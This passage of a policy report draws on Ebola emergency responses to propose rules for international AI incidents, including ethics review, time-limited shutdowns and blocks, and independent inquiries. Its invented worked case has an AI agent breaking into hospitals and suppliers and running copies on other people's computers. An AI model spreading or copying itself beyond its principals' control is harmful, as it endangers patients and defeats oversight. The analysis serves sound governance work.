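Responders could take a step before ethics review if delay would endanger life, they could reverse the step, and no smaller step would work. They would have to record what they did and report it to the board within 24 hours. For example, a cloud provider might pause a rented machine that was attacking a hospital. This exception would not cover deleting files on someone else's machine, reading private conversations or rerunning the model.

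### Is review too slow, or only a formality?

The case against review is strongest where a measure is small and the intrusion is fast. Suppose that responders want to install a program at M organisations. Let p be the probability that the program has a serious fault, and c the probability that a review would find it. The intruder has already reached N organisations, the number doubles every T days, and the review takes d days. If the program would stop the spread, and if a fault does as much damage to an organisation as the intruder does, the review prevents more harm than it causes when

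pcM > N(2^(d/T) − 1)

If a program is meant for 1,000 organisations and has a 5% chance of a serious fault, a review that finds half of such faults would spare an average of 25 organisations from one. If 42 organisations are already affected and that number doubles every two days, the intruder would reach two or three more during a four-hour review and about 18 more during a 24-hour review. Either review is worth the wait because it would spare more organisations than the delay would expose. The three weeks that WHO's committee took on average would be far too long, because the intruder could reach all 1,000 in just over nine days.

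But if the program is meant only for the 42 organisations already affected, the left side falls to about 1, and even a four-hour review does more harm than it prevents. A small group of willing organisations should therefore be able to start under an approved protocol while the panel considers the wider release. The inputs are invented, and nobody will know p precisely in an emergency, but the comparison shows that the length of a review should depend on how many people a mistake could affect.

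The Ebola record gives some support to the charge that ethics review is only a formality. WHO's committee agreed with the researchers' assessment of risks and benefits in every study in the affected countries. It repeatedly asked them to include pregnant women and children, who were especially likely to die, but gave way when insisting might have delayed a trial. But it refused to approve one study of patients in Conakry until the researchers revised it, and it ordered an extra inspection of another study. Its members also say they found no shortcuts and applied their usual standards.

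To avoid approving requests without proper scrutiny, an AI board could publish each decision with its reasons and report how often it refused or changed a request. Exercises could test whether the board finds a hidden flaw in a proposal. The board would also need a way to get responders to submit their plans for review. For example, states could limit legal protection for damage caused by a countermeasure to responders who had followed the board's conditions. A government determined to act alone could still ignore the board.

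### The worked case: a program that deletes the agent

In the worked case, the duty director declares an emergency on day 4, when the agent has reached 42 organisations and copies are running on other people's computers. Suppose the supplier in State B has 1,000 customers. The developer in State A has written a program that finds the agent's files and deletes them. The developer wants to send the program to all 1,000 customers through the supplier's automatic updates, without asking them. So far it has run the program only on its own machines.

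The proposal meets some of the conditions. There is an emergency, cleaning every organisation by hand would take more than a week, and the program has worked in the laboratory. But the developer has not tested it on hospital systems, the owners have not agreed, and more than 950 of the customers have no known infection. These customers would face the same risk as the infected ones, for little benefit. The panel therefore refuses the general release but allows a staged one.

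| Hours after declaration | Step | Organisations affected if nothing else slows the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The request arrives, and engineers begin tests on copies of hospital systems | 42 |
| 4 | The panel allows a trial at ten affected organisations that agree to it | About 45 |
| 10 | The ten report their results | About 49 |
| 12 | The panel allows use at other affected organisations that agree | About 50 |
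| 24 | The panel reviews all the results and decides about the remaining customers | About 60 |

The first ten places to run the program should be able to work on paper for a few hours, and should have a technician present and a fresh backup. Once the program has passed this trial, hospitals with emergency departments should get it next. A hospital's management can consent to a change in its computers, but a senior doctor should confirm that patients will be safe during the work. State D has no response team, so a foreign specialist explains the risks to the hospital there, and the hospital decides. If nobody can reach the owner of an infected machine, its internet provider may disconnect it, but nobody may delete files on it.

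A trial at ten organisations may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one system in ten, the trial has a 65% chance of revealing it, by the same formula used for the chance of a leak among several recipients. The chance rises to about 99% once all 42 organisations have used the program, so the later stages need monitoring too.

The responders can also learn whether the program works better than cleaning by hand. The clean-up teams can't visit every organisation on the same day, so once the emergency departments have been helped, the responders could draw lots to decide which organisations get the program first and which get a team. They would then compare how often the agent came back within two days in each group. Every organisation would get help, just as everyone eligible in Guinea was offered a vaccine.

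Suppose the program crashes the patient records system at two of the first ten organisations. The technicians restore both from their backups, the panel stops the release, and the developer looks for the fault. Under the developer's original plan, a fault this common would have hit about 200 customers at once, and the agent had never reached most of them.

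## Limiting, ending and reviewing emergency measures

In August 2014 Liberia's government sealed off a poor district of its capital to contain Ebola, and a teenager died of gunshot wounds in the protests that followed. Officials lifted the quarantine after 10 of its planned 21 days. An order to shut down an AI model or block internet traffic would also burden people who had done nothing wrong. An AI regime therefore needs limits on such orders, end dates for them, and a review that can establish what happened.

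### The quarantine of West Point

West Point, a crowded part of Monrovia, has about 80,000 residents, according to Time. In mid-August the government opened an Ebola holding centre there without warning residents. A crowd ransacked it, patients fled, and looters carried off infected mattresses. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf then authorised the security forces to quarantine the whole district, as she later confirmed in a statement. They closed it overnight on 20 August for 21 days, the longest that Ebola symptoms take to appear.

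*Inquiry Faults Liberia Force That Fired on Protesters* (Onishi, 2014) reports that the government's own health officials had advised against the quarantine. WHO's representative in Liberia had warned that a quarantine would work only with the residents' consent, which nobody sought. On the first day, the local commissioner tried to leave with her family, and angry residents threw stones. Shakie Kamara, a teenager who had gone out to buy tea and bread, was shot in both legs and bled to death. The police did not explain how residents would get food until later that day. One homeless boy told Time that he had paid a soldier less than $2 to let him out. The government announced the end of the quarantine on 29 August, and the checkpoints came down the next morning, according to news reports collected by KFF.

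WNIN (2014) reported that Lewis Brown, the information minister, still defended the aim of containing a possible outbreak. The danger was real because people in West Point lived close together with little running water. But a quarantine that people can leave for a small bribe will not contain a virus for long. The health ministry never gave Time firm case figures for the district, so nobody can say how many infections the quarantine prevented or caused.

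### Lockdowns in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone confined almost six million people to their homes for three days in September 2014. Meanwhile, 28,000 volunteers went door to door giving advice and looking for the sick, according to Medical Xpress' *SLeone says 300 sick or dead found in Ebola lockdown* (2014). MSF warned that people might hide cases and so spread the disease further, according to Global Voices' *Surviving Sierra Leone's Three-Day Ebola Lockdown* (2014).

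The lockdown's results are hard to judge because the counts differ widely. Just after it ended, a health official said it had helped find 22 new infections (DW, *No Ebola let up in West Africa*, 2014). The following April, Sahid's *Ebola lockdowns* (2015) put the number at 263.

A second national lockdown in March 2015 found at least 10 new cases. Reports of suspected cases rose from 451 the week before to 802 the week after, which the national Ebola centre took as proof of success. But volunteers were also visiting homes to explain how to report illness, and those visits might have had the same effect without confinement. The lockdown mainly hurt people who live on each day's earnings. A fish seller who usually made about $28 in a weekend earned nothing, and some households broke the rules to look for food because promised deliveries had not come.

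### What agreement with communities added

A quarantine in Mawah, a Liberian village of about 800 people, went very differently. *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission* (Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues, 2015) describes how officials spent about 11 days discussing it with the chief and elders. The leaders accepted closed markets and limits on travel, but asked for food, a clinic and access to their rice fields across the river. Two approved canoe pilots then ferried farmers over at fixed hours. But the food and the clinic arrived ten days or more after the quarantine began.

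Ebola killed 19 of 22 patients in Mawah, and there were no new cases after 2 October. Ambulances took the sick away just as the quarantine started, so Nyenswah and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about which step stopped the virus.

MSF researchers heard similar views elsewhere in Liberia in group discussions with 432 people (Pellecchia, Crestani and colleagues, 2015, *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia*). Participants said that neighbours shunned quarantined families, and that people under quarantine hid ordinary illnesses. Near Mount Barclay, by contrast, 52 contacts of two patients agreed to see a health worker every day and could still go out for food or work.

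The evidence on burials is better because researchers counted infections. Tiffany, Dalziel and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial*, investigated 45 burials and found an average of 2.58 possible new cases from each. They estimated that Red Cross burial teams had prevented between 1,411 and 10,452 cases. The range is wide because many people who touched a body had also nursed the patient, and the researchers could not tell whether the burial or the nursing had infected them.

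A burial team can only help if the family reports the death. According to *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, early teams in Sierra Leone may have discouraged reporting by loading unmarked body bags into a truck and keeping relatives from watching. With advice from religious leaders, the authorities then changed the procedure so that families could watch, a religious leader could say a last prayer, and a dry ritual replaced the washing of the body.

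More than 6,000 religious leaders also learned to promote safe burials. *Engaging religious leaders to promote safe burial practices* (Lyons, Winters and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 3,540 people. About 89% of those who had heard an imam or pastor promote safe burials said they would accept one, compared with 77% of those who had not. The survey measured intentions, not behaviour, and people who listen to religious leaders may have been more cooperative to begin with.

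These studies give good reason to think that people follow a restriction more readily when they have helped shape it, and that force can lead people to hide cases. However, none of the studies compares similar communities with and without an agreement.

### The usual tests for restricting rights

The main international standard for restricting rights in an emergency dates from 1984, when a United Nations council adopted the Siracusa Principles, as Friedman and Gostin, in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies*, explain. Together with later UN guidance, the principles set these tests:

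- **Legality.** A clear and public law already allows the measure.
- **Necessity.** The measure meets a pressing need, such as protecting health.
- **Proportionality.** It can achieve its purpose, and its harm is not excessive for the benefit.
- **Least restrictive means.** No milder measure would do the job.
- **Non-discrimination.** It does not single people out unfairly.

The government must show that a measure meets the required standard, and the people affected must be able to challenge it. Public health ethics adds a duty to support or compensate people who bear a burden to protect everyone. In May 2026, WHO accordingly advised the DRC and Uganda to provide food, water, money and psychosocial support to people whose movements they restricted.

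The quarantine of West Point met a pressing need but did badly on most of the other tests. A prominent lawyer complained that the government had never made its emergency powers clear. Daily monitoring of contacts was a less restrictive option, and support for the residents came late.

### Three AI measures

**Cutting off a model.** The least restrictive means test is especially useful here, because a shutdown can look justified until somebody compares it with a smaller step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intrusion would reach 1,000 organisations without action. Stopping one agent and revoking its passwords would protect 900 of them and disrupt the work of 10 others. Suspending the whole model would protect 950 and disrupt 200. Suspension is clearly better than doing nothing, but compared with the narrower step, it protects only 50 more organisations and disrupts 190 more. Suspension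 is therefore worth choosing only if an intrusion does nearly four times as much harm as a disruption.

If a full suspension is unavoidable, hospitals could keep using an older version of the model that does not share the fault. Patients' safety should count for more than the developer's lost revenue, since the tests exist to protect people.

A state can block the addresses that an AI agent uses, but thousands of unrelated websites may share one address at a large cloud provider. A blocking order should list only the addresses needed to cut off the agent, and technicians should check whether the block has taken other services offline. Blocking every service from the developer's home country would rarely pass the non-discrimination test.

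A government may want to forbid a developer or a victim to talk about an incident until engineers have fixed the weakness. This can prevent copycat attacks, but it also lets officials hide their own mistakes. The order should cover only the technical details that an attacker could use, and it should never stop anyone from warning the incident body, a court, a doctor or an affected customer about the danger. A ban on mentioning the incident at all would almost always fail the least-restrictive-means test.

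### Consultation when hours matter

Officials in a hurry will say that consultation costs lives, and sometimes it does. The talks in Mawah lasted about 11 days, and people went on falling ill meanwhile. If an intrusion doubled every two days, a delay of 11 days would multiply the number of victims by

2^(11/2) ≈ 45

Discussion on that scale is impossible in the middle of a fast incident. But the order to quarantine West Point took almost no time to issue, and it led to a riot and a death, and the quarantine ended less than halfway through its planned length. Issuing an order quickly achieves little if people refuse to cooperate. For example, hospitals that distrust an order to disconnect their software may quietly reconnect it.

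Most of the consultation can take place before any emergency. Hospitals, patients' groups and small firms could help decide which services must stay on, how long a clinic can work with paper records and whom to call at night. During an incident, responders would call these groups' representatives within the four hours already set aside for consulting governments. If four hours is too long to wait, officials could take an easily reversible step first and then make the calls within a day.

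States without AI developers need particular attention, because a decision made elsewhere could cut off a model that their clinics rely on. Community leaders in Liberia told Pellecchia and colleagues that nobody had involved them in decisions about quarantine, and these states could easily have the same complaint. Before the incident body recommends suspending a service, it should check which countries would lose it. Each of them should be able to propose a narrower measure and demand a hearing. The emergency fund could pay for a technical adviser whom the state chooses, since a government that cannot assess the evidence would gain little from a hearing.

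The fund should also compensate clinics and small firms quickly, then recover the money from the developer if it was at fault. If 50 clinics each lost $2,000 a day for two days, the bill would be $200,000, a sixth of the $1.2 million estimated earlier for cleaning the infected systems. Large companies could rely on insurance. Compensation also makes officials consider the cost before they order a shutdown, though an official who fears the bill may hesitate too long.

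### How a health emergency ends

WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the Emergency Committee on Ebola met three times in 2026, on 19 May, 18 August and 17 November. The August meeting took five hours and led to new recommendations six days later (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The Director-General updated them again on 25 November, asking for intensified work where infections are rising in the DRC and targeted checks on exposed travellers elsewhere (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026). Each renewal therefore lets WHO change the advice as well as extend it.

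The International Health Regulations also allow standing recommendations for longer-term risks, and set no time limit for them. ASIL Insights (2024) notes that the Director-General still gave the standing recommendations on COVID-19 and mpox an end date.

These dates do not bind governments. A travel ban or quarantine continues until the state that imposed it lifts it. People interviewed by Pellecchia and colleagues said the Liberian authorities kept cremating the dead after deaths had fallen and safe burials had become possible again. Renewal can also become routine. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014 and was still extending it more than ten years later.

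Stopping too early is also dangerous. Liberia had no new Ebola cases for nine weeks from 6 April 2014, and WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began to withdraw, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*. Genetic evidence suggests that the first wave had died out, but the virus then came back from across the border. Responders can therefore lift restrictions in one country but keep watching for new cases there until the outbreak next door ends.

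### Expiry rules for AI

The periods below are placeholders, chosen so that the most intrusive measures end soonest.

| Measure | First period | Each renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Order of silence | 12 hours | 12 hours, once only |
| Suspension of a whole model | 24 hours | 3 days |
| Block on traffic | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Emergency declaration | 7 days, if the committee confirms it on the first day | 7 days |

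The incident body can only recommend measures, so each state would have to write these limits into its own law. A state could extend an order only if it published its reasons and let a court hear objections. The ethics board would decide whether to renew an order of silence, and the standing committee would advise on renewing other orders.

Anyone seeking to renew an emergency measure should have to show that the danger continues and that a narrower measure would not be enough, and to report what harm the current one has done so far. The people and states affected should have a chance to respond. After 30 days the emergency powers should end, and any further restriction should be made under ordinary law. This would make it harder for an AI emergency to drag on as the polio emergency has.

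A block with a fixed end date could also expire while an agent was still active. The committee should therefore vote before the deadline, and the director could extend a measure once, by 12 hours, if the members could not meet.

Deciding when the danger has passed will be harder than it is for Ebola. WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last patient recovers or dies, twice the longest incubation period. A copy of an AI agent has no incubation period and could lie unused on a disk for years. A workable rule might be to end the emergency after seven days without a new victim, provided most users have installed the repair, and to keep a confidential alert in place for some months after that.

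### What became of the Ebola panels' advice

*The Ebola Outbreak* compares proposals for reforming WHO from four panels that examined the West Africa epidemic in 2015 and 2016. They were the Stocking panel, which WHO had appointed; the Harvard and London panel; a commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine; and a group appointed by the UN Secretary-General and led by Jakaya Kikwete of Tanzania. All four were critical. According to *Epidemic Failure*, the UN group called the epidemic a preventable tragedy. Others faulted the late declaration of an emergency.

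None of the panels could compel a government or an official to hand over records. WHO appointed the panel with the closest access to its staff, while the outside panels relied on interviews, published documents and whatever people chose to give them. The public learned of the internal warnings of June 2014 from leaked emails, months before the first panel finished its work.

| Recommendation | Panel | Outcome |
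|---|---|---|
| A unified emergency operation within WHO | All four | WHO created its Health Emergencies Programme in 2016 |
| A $100 million contingency fund | WHO's panel | The fund had about a third of that in November 2016 |
| A 5% rise in states' compulsory payments to WHO | WHO's panel | States agreed to 3% in 2017 |
| An alert level below a full emergency | WHO's panel | States rejected it in the talks on the 2024 amendments |
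| A standing committee with the power to declare | Harvard and London | Not adopted |
| A UN council on health crises | UN group | Not created |

States mostly accepted changes that WHO could make within its own organisation, and resisted those that would have required them to pay more or give up control. Follow-up on earlier advice was also weak. *Public health round-up* (2015) reports that WHO convened another committee in August 2015, partly to find out how far states had carried out the 2011 advice on the influenza pandemic. That advice had included a contingency fund of $100 million, which did not exist when Ebola broke out.

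### What aviation does differently

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, an air accident automatically triggers an investigation, which the state where it happened must open. The investigators have a right of access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. They must be independent, and they work separately from any prosecution. They can issue a safety recommendation at any point, even before the final report. A state that receives one from another state has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

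Above all, the Ebola panels lacked aviation's duty to reply to advice. This duty does not force anyone to act, but it makes a refusal visible, and other airlines and regulators can act on the same advice. Even in aviation, though, China had published no final report three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022. Governments would be at least as tempted to withhold a report about an advanced AI system.

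Air investigators also start with advantages that AI investigators would not have. Aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash, and engineers understand most of the ways a wing or an engine can fail. Investigators of an AI incident might establish every step an agent took and still be unable to explain why its training produced that behaviour. In that case, they should say so openly in their report and recommend safeguards that do not depend on the explanation.

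### What an AI review needs

Neither of the two inquiries into the West Point shootings had both independence and access to security officials. The president's board of inquiry, made up of officials from the army, the police and other security agencies, concluded that soldiers had fired only into the air. Liberia's human rights commission interviewed 40 people and found that the forces had fired into the crowd, but defence and police officials refused to cooperate with it. Neither report was public when Onishi wrote in November 2014. A military board later punished several soldiers, and the government maintained that nobody had proved the army responsible for Kamara's death, according to VOA. The commission recommended a public apology and compensation, The New Dawn reported. Kamara's relatives had received $2,000 from a presidential aide.

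An AI review would need the power to compel access to logs, test results, staff and the model itself, under the safeguards already proposed for secret material. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had no such power and depended on OpenAI's invitation. States should make it an offence to destroy or withhold records once a review has begun. In return, statements that witnesses are compelled to make should have the same protection in court as a developer's honest notice.

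The reviewers should come from outside the developer, the governments involved and the incident body. The director must not choose them, because they have to examine the director's decisions too. A fixed budget would prevent anyone from ending an awkward inquiry by cutting its funding. At least one reviewer should come from a country harmed by the emergency measures, because the reviewers should assess whether those measures did more harm than the agent.

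Every declared emergency, and a few near misses each year, should get a full review. The reviewers would publish the basic facts after 30 days and a final report within a year. A government could remove technical secrets, subject to the same outside check as other withheld evidence, and the reviewers would mark each gap in the report.

Developers and states would answer each recommendation within 90 days. The incident body would keep a public list of the answers, and after a year an independent reviewer would check whether the promised changes had been made. Voters and customers could then see who had refused a recommendation, although the fate of the contingency fund suggests that this would not make an unwilling government pay for a reform.

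### The worked case from day 4 to the final report

When the duty director declares an emergency on day 4, State B wants the developer in State A to suspend its whole model. Clinics in State D use that model to read X-rays. The copies of the agent run on other people's computers, so the suspension would not stop them. It would therefore fail the proportionality test, because it could not achieve its purpose. The director recommends closing only the accounts that the agent used.

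State C blocks all traffic from the cloud provider that hosts several copies, which also cuts off the booking system of 50 clinics in State D.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | State C imposes its block, and State D objects and asks for a narrower one |
| 5 | The provider isolates the infected machines, and the agent stops spreading |
| 6 | The block lapses after 48 hours, because State C can't show that it is still needed, and the fund pays the clinics $200,000 |
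| 11 | The committee renews the emergency for a week, because teams are still cleaning infected systems |
| 18 | The clean-up is over and nobody has found a new victim, so the emergency lapses and a confidential alert remains |
| 34 | The reviewers publish the basic facts |
| 94 | The developer delivers its own report on causes, and the committee decides whether to end the alert |
| About 370 | The final report appears, and the 90 days for replies begin |

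The reviewers might find that State C could have blocked four addresses instead of the whole provider, and that its officials had no list showing who else used them. They would recommend that every contact point keep such a list. State C would then have 90 days to agree or explain publicly why it would not.

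## Choosing the legal form and the host institution

None of the duties proposed so far has a legal basis, and no office exists to administer them. States could write them into a treaty, adopt them as regulations that bind every member that doesn't object, or begin with a voluntary arrangement among a few countries that others join later. Only a voluntary arrangement could plausibly be working within a year. Its main weakness is that the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, signed neither of the two declarations on the subject that other governments issued in the autumn of 2026.

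### Four legal forms

| Form | When it binds a state | Example | Time from adoption to taking force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | When the state ratifies it | Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | One month |
| | | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Not in force after 18 months |
| Regulations with an opt-out | Unless the state objects in time | 2024 amendments to the health rules | Over 15 months |
| Small group that others join | When the state ratifies or joins | Budapest Convention on cybercrime, 2001 | About two and a half years |
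| Voluntary arrangement | Never | OECD reporting framework, 2025 | At once |

States can adopt a treaty quickly if it requires little of them. The nuclear convention requires warnings and information but no money, and states adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl accident. They already had a host in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had published guidelines on the subject the year before the accident. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and states can't sign it until they settle who gets vaccines in return for samples.

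The opt-out method would be hard to copy for AI incidents. WHO's constitution lets its Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of health subjects, and these bind every member that does not reject them. No organisation has that power over AI incidents. States would first have to create it by treaty, so an opt-out could only speed up later changes to an AI regime.

### The record of the 2024 amendments

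The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The Director-General formally notified states that September, and they then had ten months to object. The amendments took force on 19 September 2025 and now bind 184 of the 197 parties, most of which accepted them by not objecting.

The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. The American government objected that the amendments would give WHO too much influence over national policy, although WHO's recommendations are still not binding. Austria objected largely as a formality, to give its parliament time to vote. A state that rejects the amendments stays under the older text, so two versions of the rules are in force at once.

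For disease this is tolerable, because an outbreak can start almost anywhere and one missing state leaves a modest gap. In AI, two missing states could leave out most of the developers whose systems might cause an incident. An opt-out brings in many states, but it can't ensure that the most important ones stay in.

The US withdrawal from WHO took effect separately, in January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth and reduced its staff. WHO still declared the Ebola emergency quickly in May 2026, though nobody can say whether it would have found the outbreak sooner with more funding. Leaving WHO does not necessarily end a state's duties under the health rules, because they also bind a few non-members, such as Liechtenstein.

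An AI incident body should expect a large member to leave at some point. It could take no more than, say, a tenth of its budget from any one state or company, and keep its contact list and software where no single government can switch them off.

### Whether binding rules changed behaviour

The duty to notify and the legal test for an emergency were equally binding in 2014 and 2026, so legal form can't explain why WHO declared an emergency so much faster the second time. The people in charge had changed, and they had learned from the earlier failure.

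Governments mostly followed the rules when they had little to lose by it. The DRC and Uganda notified WHO promptly in 2026. But in both epidemics governments imposed broad travel bans, even though Article 43, which limits such bans, is as binding as the duty to notify.

This comparison probably understates what the rules achieved. Because states had accepted binding rules years earlier, every state had an office that WHO could reach at any hour, and Tedros could declare an emergency without first negotiating for the authority. Purely voluntary norms did worse in at least one case. WHO asked for prompt Ebola trial results, but none had appeared on the American register by late 2017.

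The evidence from AI is limited but supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office, where the law arguably required it, and took 83 days to inform Australia, where no rule required it. The two cases also differ because Hugging Face had already made its breach public. On balance, binding rules seem most useful for companies and for setting up permanent offices, and much less useful for restraining a government under political pressure at home.

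### What the Grok episode cost

In December 2025 users discovered that they could upload a photograph of a real person and tell Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. Some of the images showed children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists what governments did over the following weeks:

- Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok.
- Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.
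- French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network on which Grok runs.
- Brazil's chief prosecutor called on X to stop the images within five days.
- India demanded compliance reports.
- The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.
- California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

xAI responded by blocking such images in places where they were illegal. A woman's protection therefore depended on the law where the person making the image happened to be, even if she lived somewhere with strict rules.

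Just Security blames missing channels between governments more than a lack of will, since the major regulators reacted within days. This explanation is only partly convincing. An incident body could have collected the evidence once, shared it with every regulator and asked xAI for a single worldwide fix. But xAI could have refused, and the body could not have given other countries a law like Britain's online safety law. Separate pressure from individual countries also helped get xAI to change its product. The clearest harm was to countries whose regulators had little influence over xAI and nobody to ask for help.

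### The proposals of autumn 2026

Most current proposals build on a short statement of 21 September, reproduced with its signatories in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

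**Singapore's pilot.** Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most practical proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the work, and a wider framework only after they had learned the practical difficulties from the pilot. Developers would report incidents and near misses, and so would businesses and governments that use AI. In the worked case, the hospital in State B could therefore report before the developer knew about the incident.

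Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway promised expert talks afterwards but set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Wong was also describing a way to learn from incidents. A system that collects reports for later study can work even if it is too slow to warn a hospital.

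The **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security**, a declaration of 9 November, comes closer to an emergency system. Its signatories call rapid alert systems essential (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also want to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between companies and governments. Developers promise ways to shut down models within their control, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

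On a host institution, however, the signatories agreed only on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text contains no deadline for an alert, no contact list and no duty to answer. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves it out, a difference that lawyers would have debated at length in a treaty.

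Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call on the first day. A Dutch list the next day added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and by 23 November President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

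At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot carry out the measures alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from each other. Neither account mentions an emergency declaration or a time limit for warning other states.

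One year is very short for a framework this broad. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to push it through. States might be able to conclude a short agreement on incident notices within a year, as they did with the nuclear convention. They could negotiate it separately, without waiting for agreement on testing and oversight.

### Existing law or a new body

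States already have some law to work with. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines that it must have known were in its waters. A state that knows an AI agent on its territory is attacking hospitals abroad might owe a similar warning. The Budapest Convention has round-the-clock contact points, and since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, which more than 100 states have joined. Using these arrangements would avoid years of negotiation and spare small governments another set of meetings and forms.

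But a court decides years after the harm, and the Albanian precedent applies only if the home state knew of the danger. The Budapest network helps its own parties with criminal investigations, and an agent that broke into a supplier without anyone directing it may not fit an offence that requires intent. Existing law also makes nobody responsible for combining evidence from several countries, which was the step missing between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July.

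Supporters of a new body often cite the IAEA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in New Delhi in February that the world "urgently" needed something similar for AI. Just Security recommends building up to such an agency later, warning that the IAEA's ratification took a decade. That figure seems too pessimistic, since President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it began work in July 1957. However, an earlier American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed in the 1940s.

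Even three and a half years is a long time in AI. Nuclear inspectors also count material that is hard to hide, whereas model weights are easy to copy onto a disk. A new agency may eventually be the best host, particularly if states want it to declare emergencies, but it is a poor starting point because nothing would happen until it opened.

### Candidate hosts

The table gives rough judgements, since none of the existing organisations has handled an international AI emergency.

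| Host | Membership | Technical skill | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | Almost every state | Limited, apart from its scientific panel | Slow to agree, though a small office could act fast | High among states without AI developers, doubtful in Washington |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich states, without China or India | Strong on definitions and data | Slow, with no emergency role | Good among members |
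| Network of government AI institutes | About ten founding members, including the United States but not China | The strongest | Potentially fast, but untested | Good with developers, little known elsewhere |
| EU AI Office | 27 states | Good | Fast with companies it supervises | Companies fear penalties, and other states have no vote |
| New agency | Any state that joins | Has to recruit | Years to set up, then possibly fast | Depends on its rules |

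The UN has the best claim to speak for likely victims. Governments met for two days in July at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The UN's scientific panel presented a preliminary report there and warned that safeguards were falling behind (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). Neither body was set up to answer emergency calls around the clock.

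The OECD already has a common reporting framework, and its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, stressed the importance of coordinated incident reporting at a session in New Delhi in February (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). The OECD would be well placed to maintain the categories and statistics. Singapore, which proposed the pilot, is not a member, so the OECD would have to let non-members take part as equals.

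The AI institutes have the people most likely to understand an agent's logs. Just Security proposes a rapid response network among them, with binding commitments to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of harm crossing a border. It would include China, whose own network of AI safety bodies has a different structure. Separate agreements between governments would oblige each party to provide a minimum response when another reports a serious harm. The time limit is reasonable for a first attempt, although an intrusion that doubles every two days would grow by 40% to 100% before the data arrived. The larger difficulty is that an institute may lack the authority to demand records from a company or send them abroad.

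The European AI Office has legal authority over developers, and OpenAI already reports to it. But that authority makes it less suited to being the hub, because its investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face report gives other companies little reason to report a near miss voluntarily. It would work better as one member of the system, required to forward warnings beyond the EU.

No candidate does well in every column, and a new agency would not do well in any of them at first. For now, the institutes could take in and analyse notices, the OECD could maintain the forms, and the UN could pass warnings to states outside the group. With the work split this way, each organisation might expect another to act, so one duty officer would have to be in charge of every incident.

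### Would the United States and China take part?

The immediate signs are poor. President Trump played down the risks of AI in September, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026), and the agreement he reached with leading executives that month relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)). The federal government has since demanded incident reports but has not promised to share them abroad. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, so it may prefer its own host institution.

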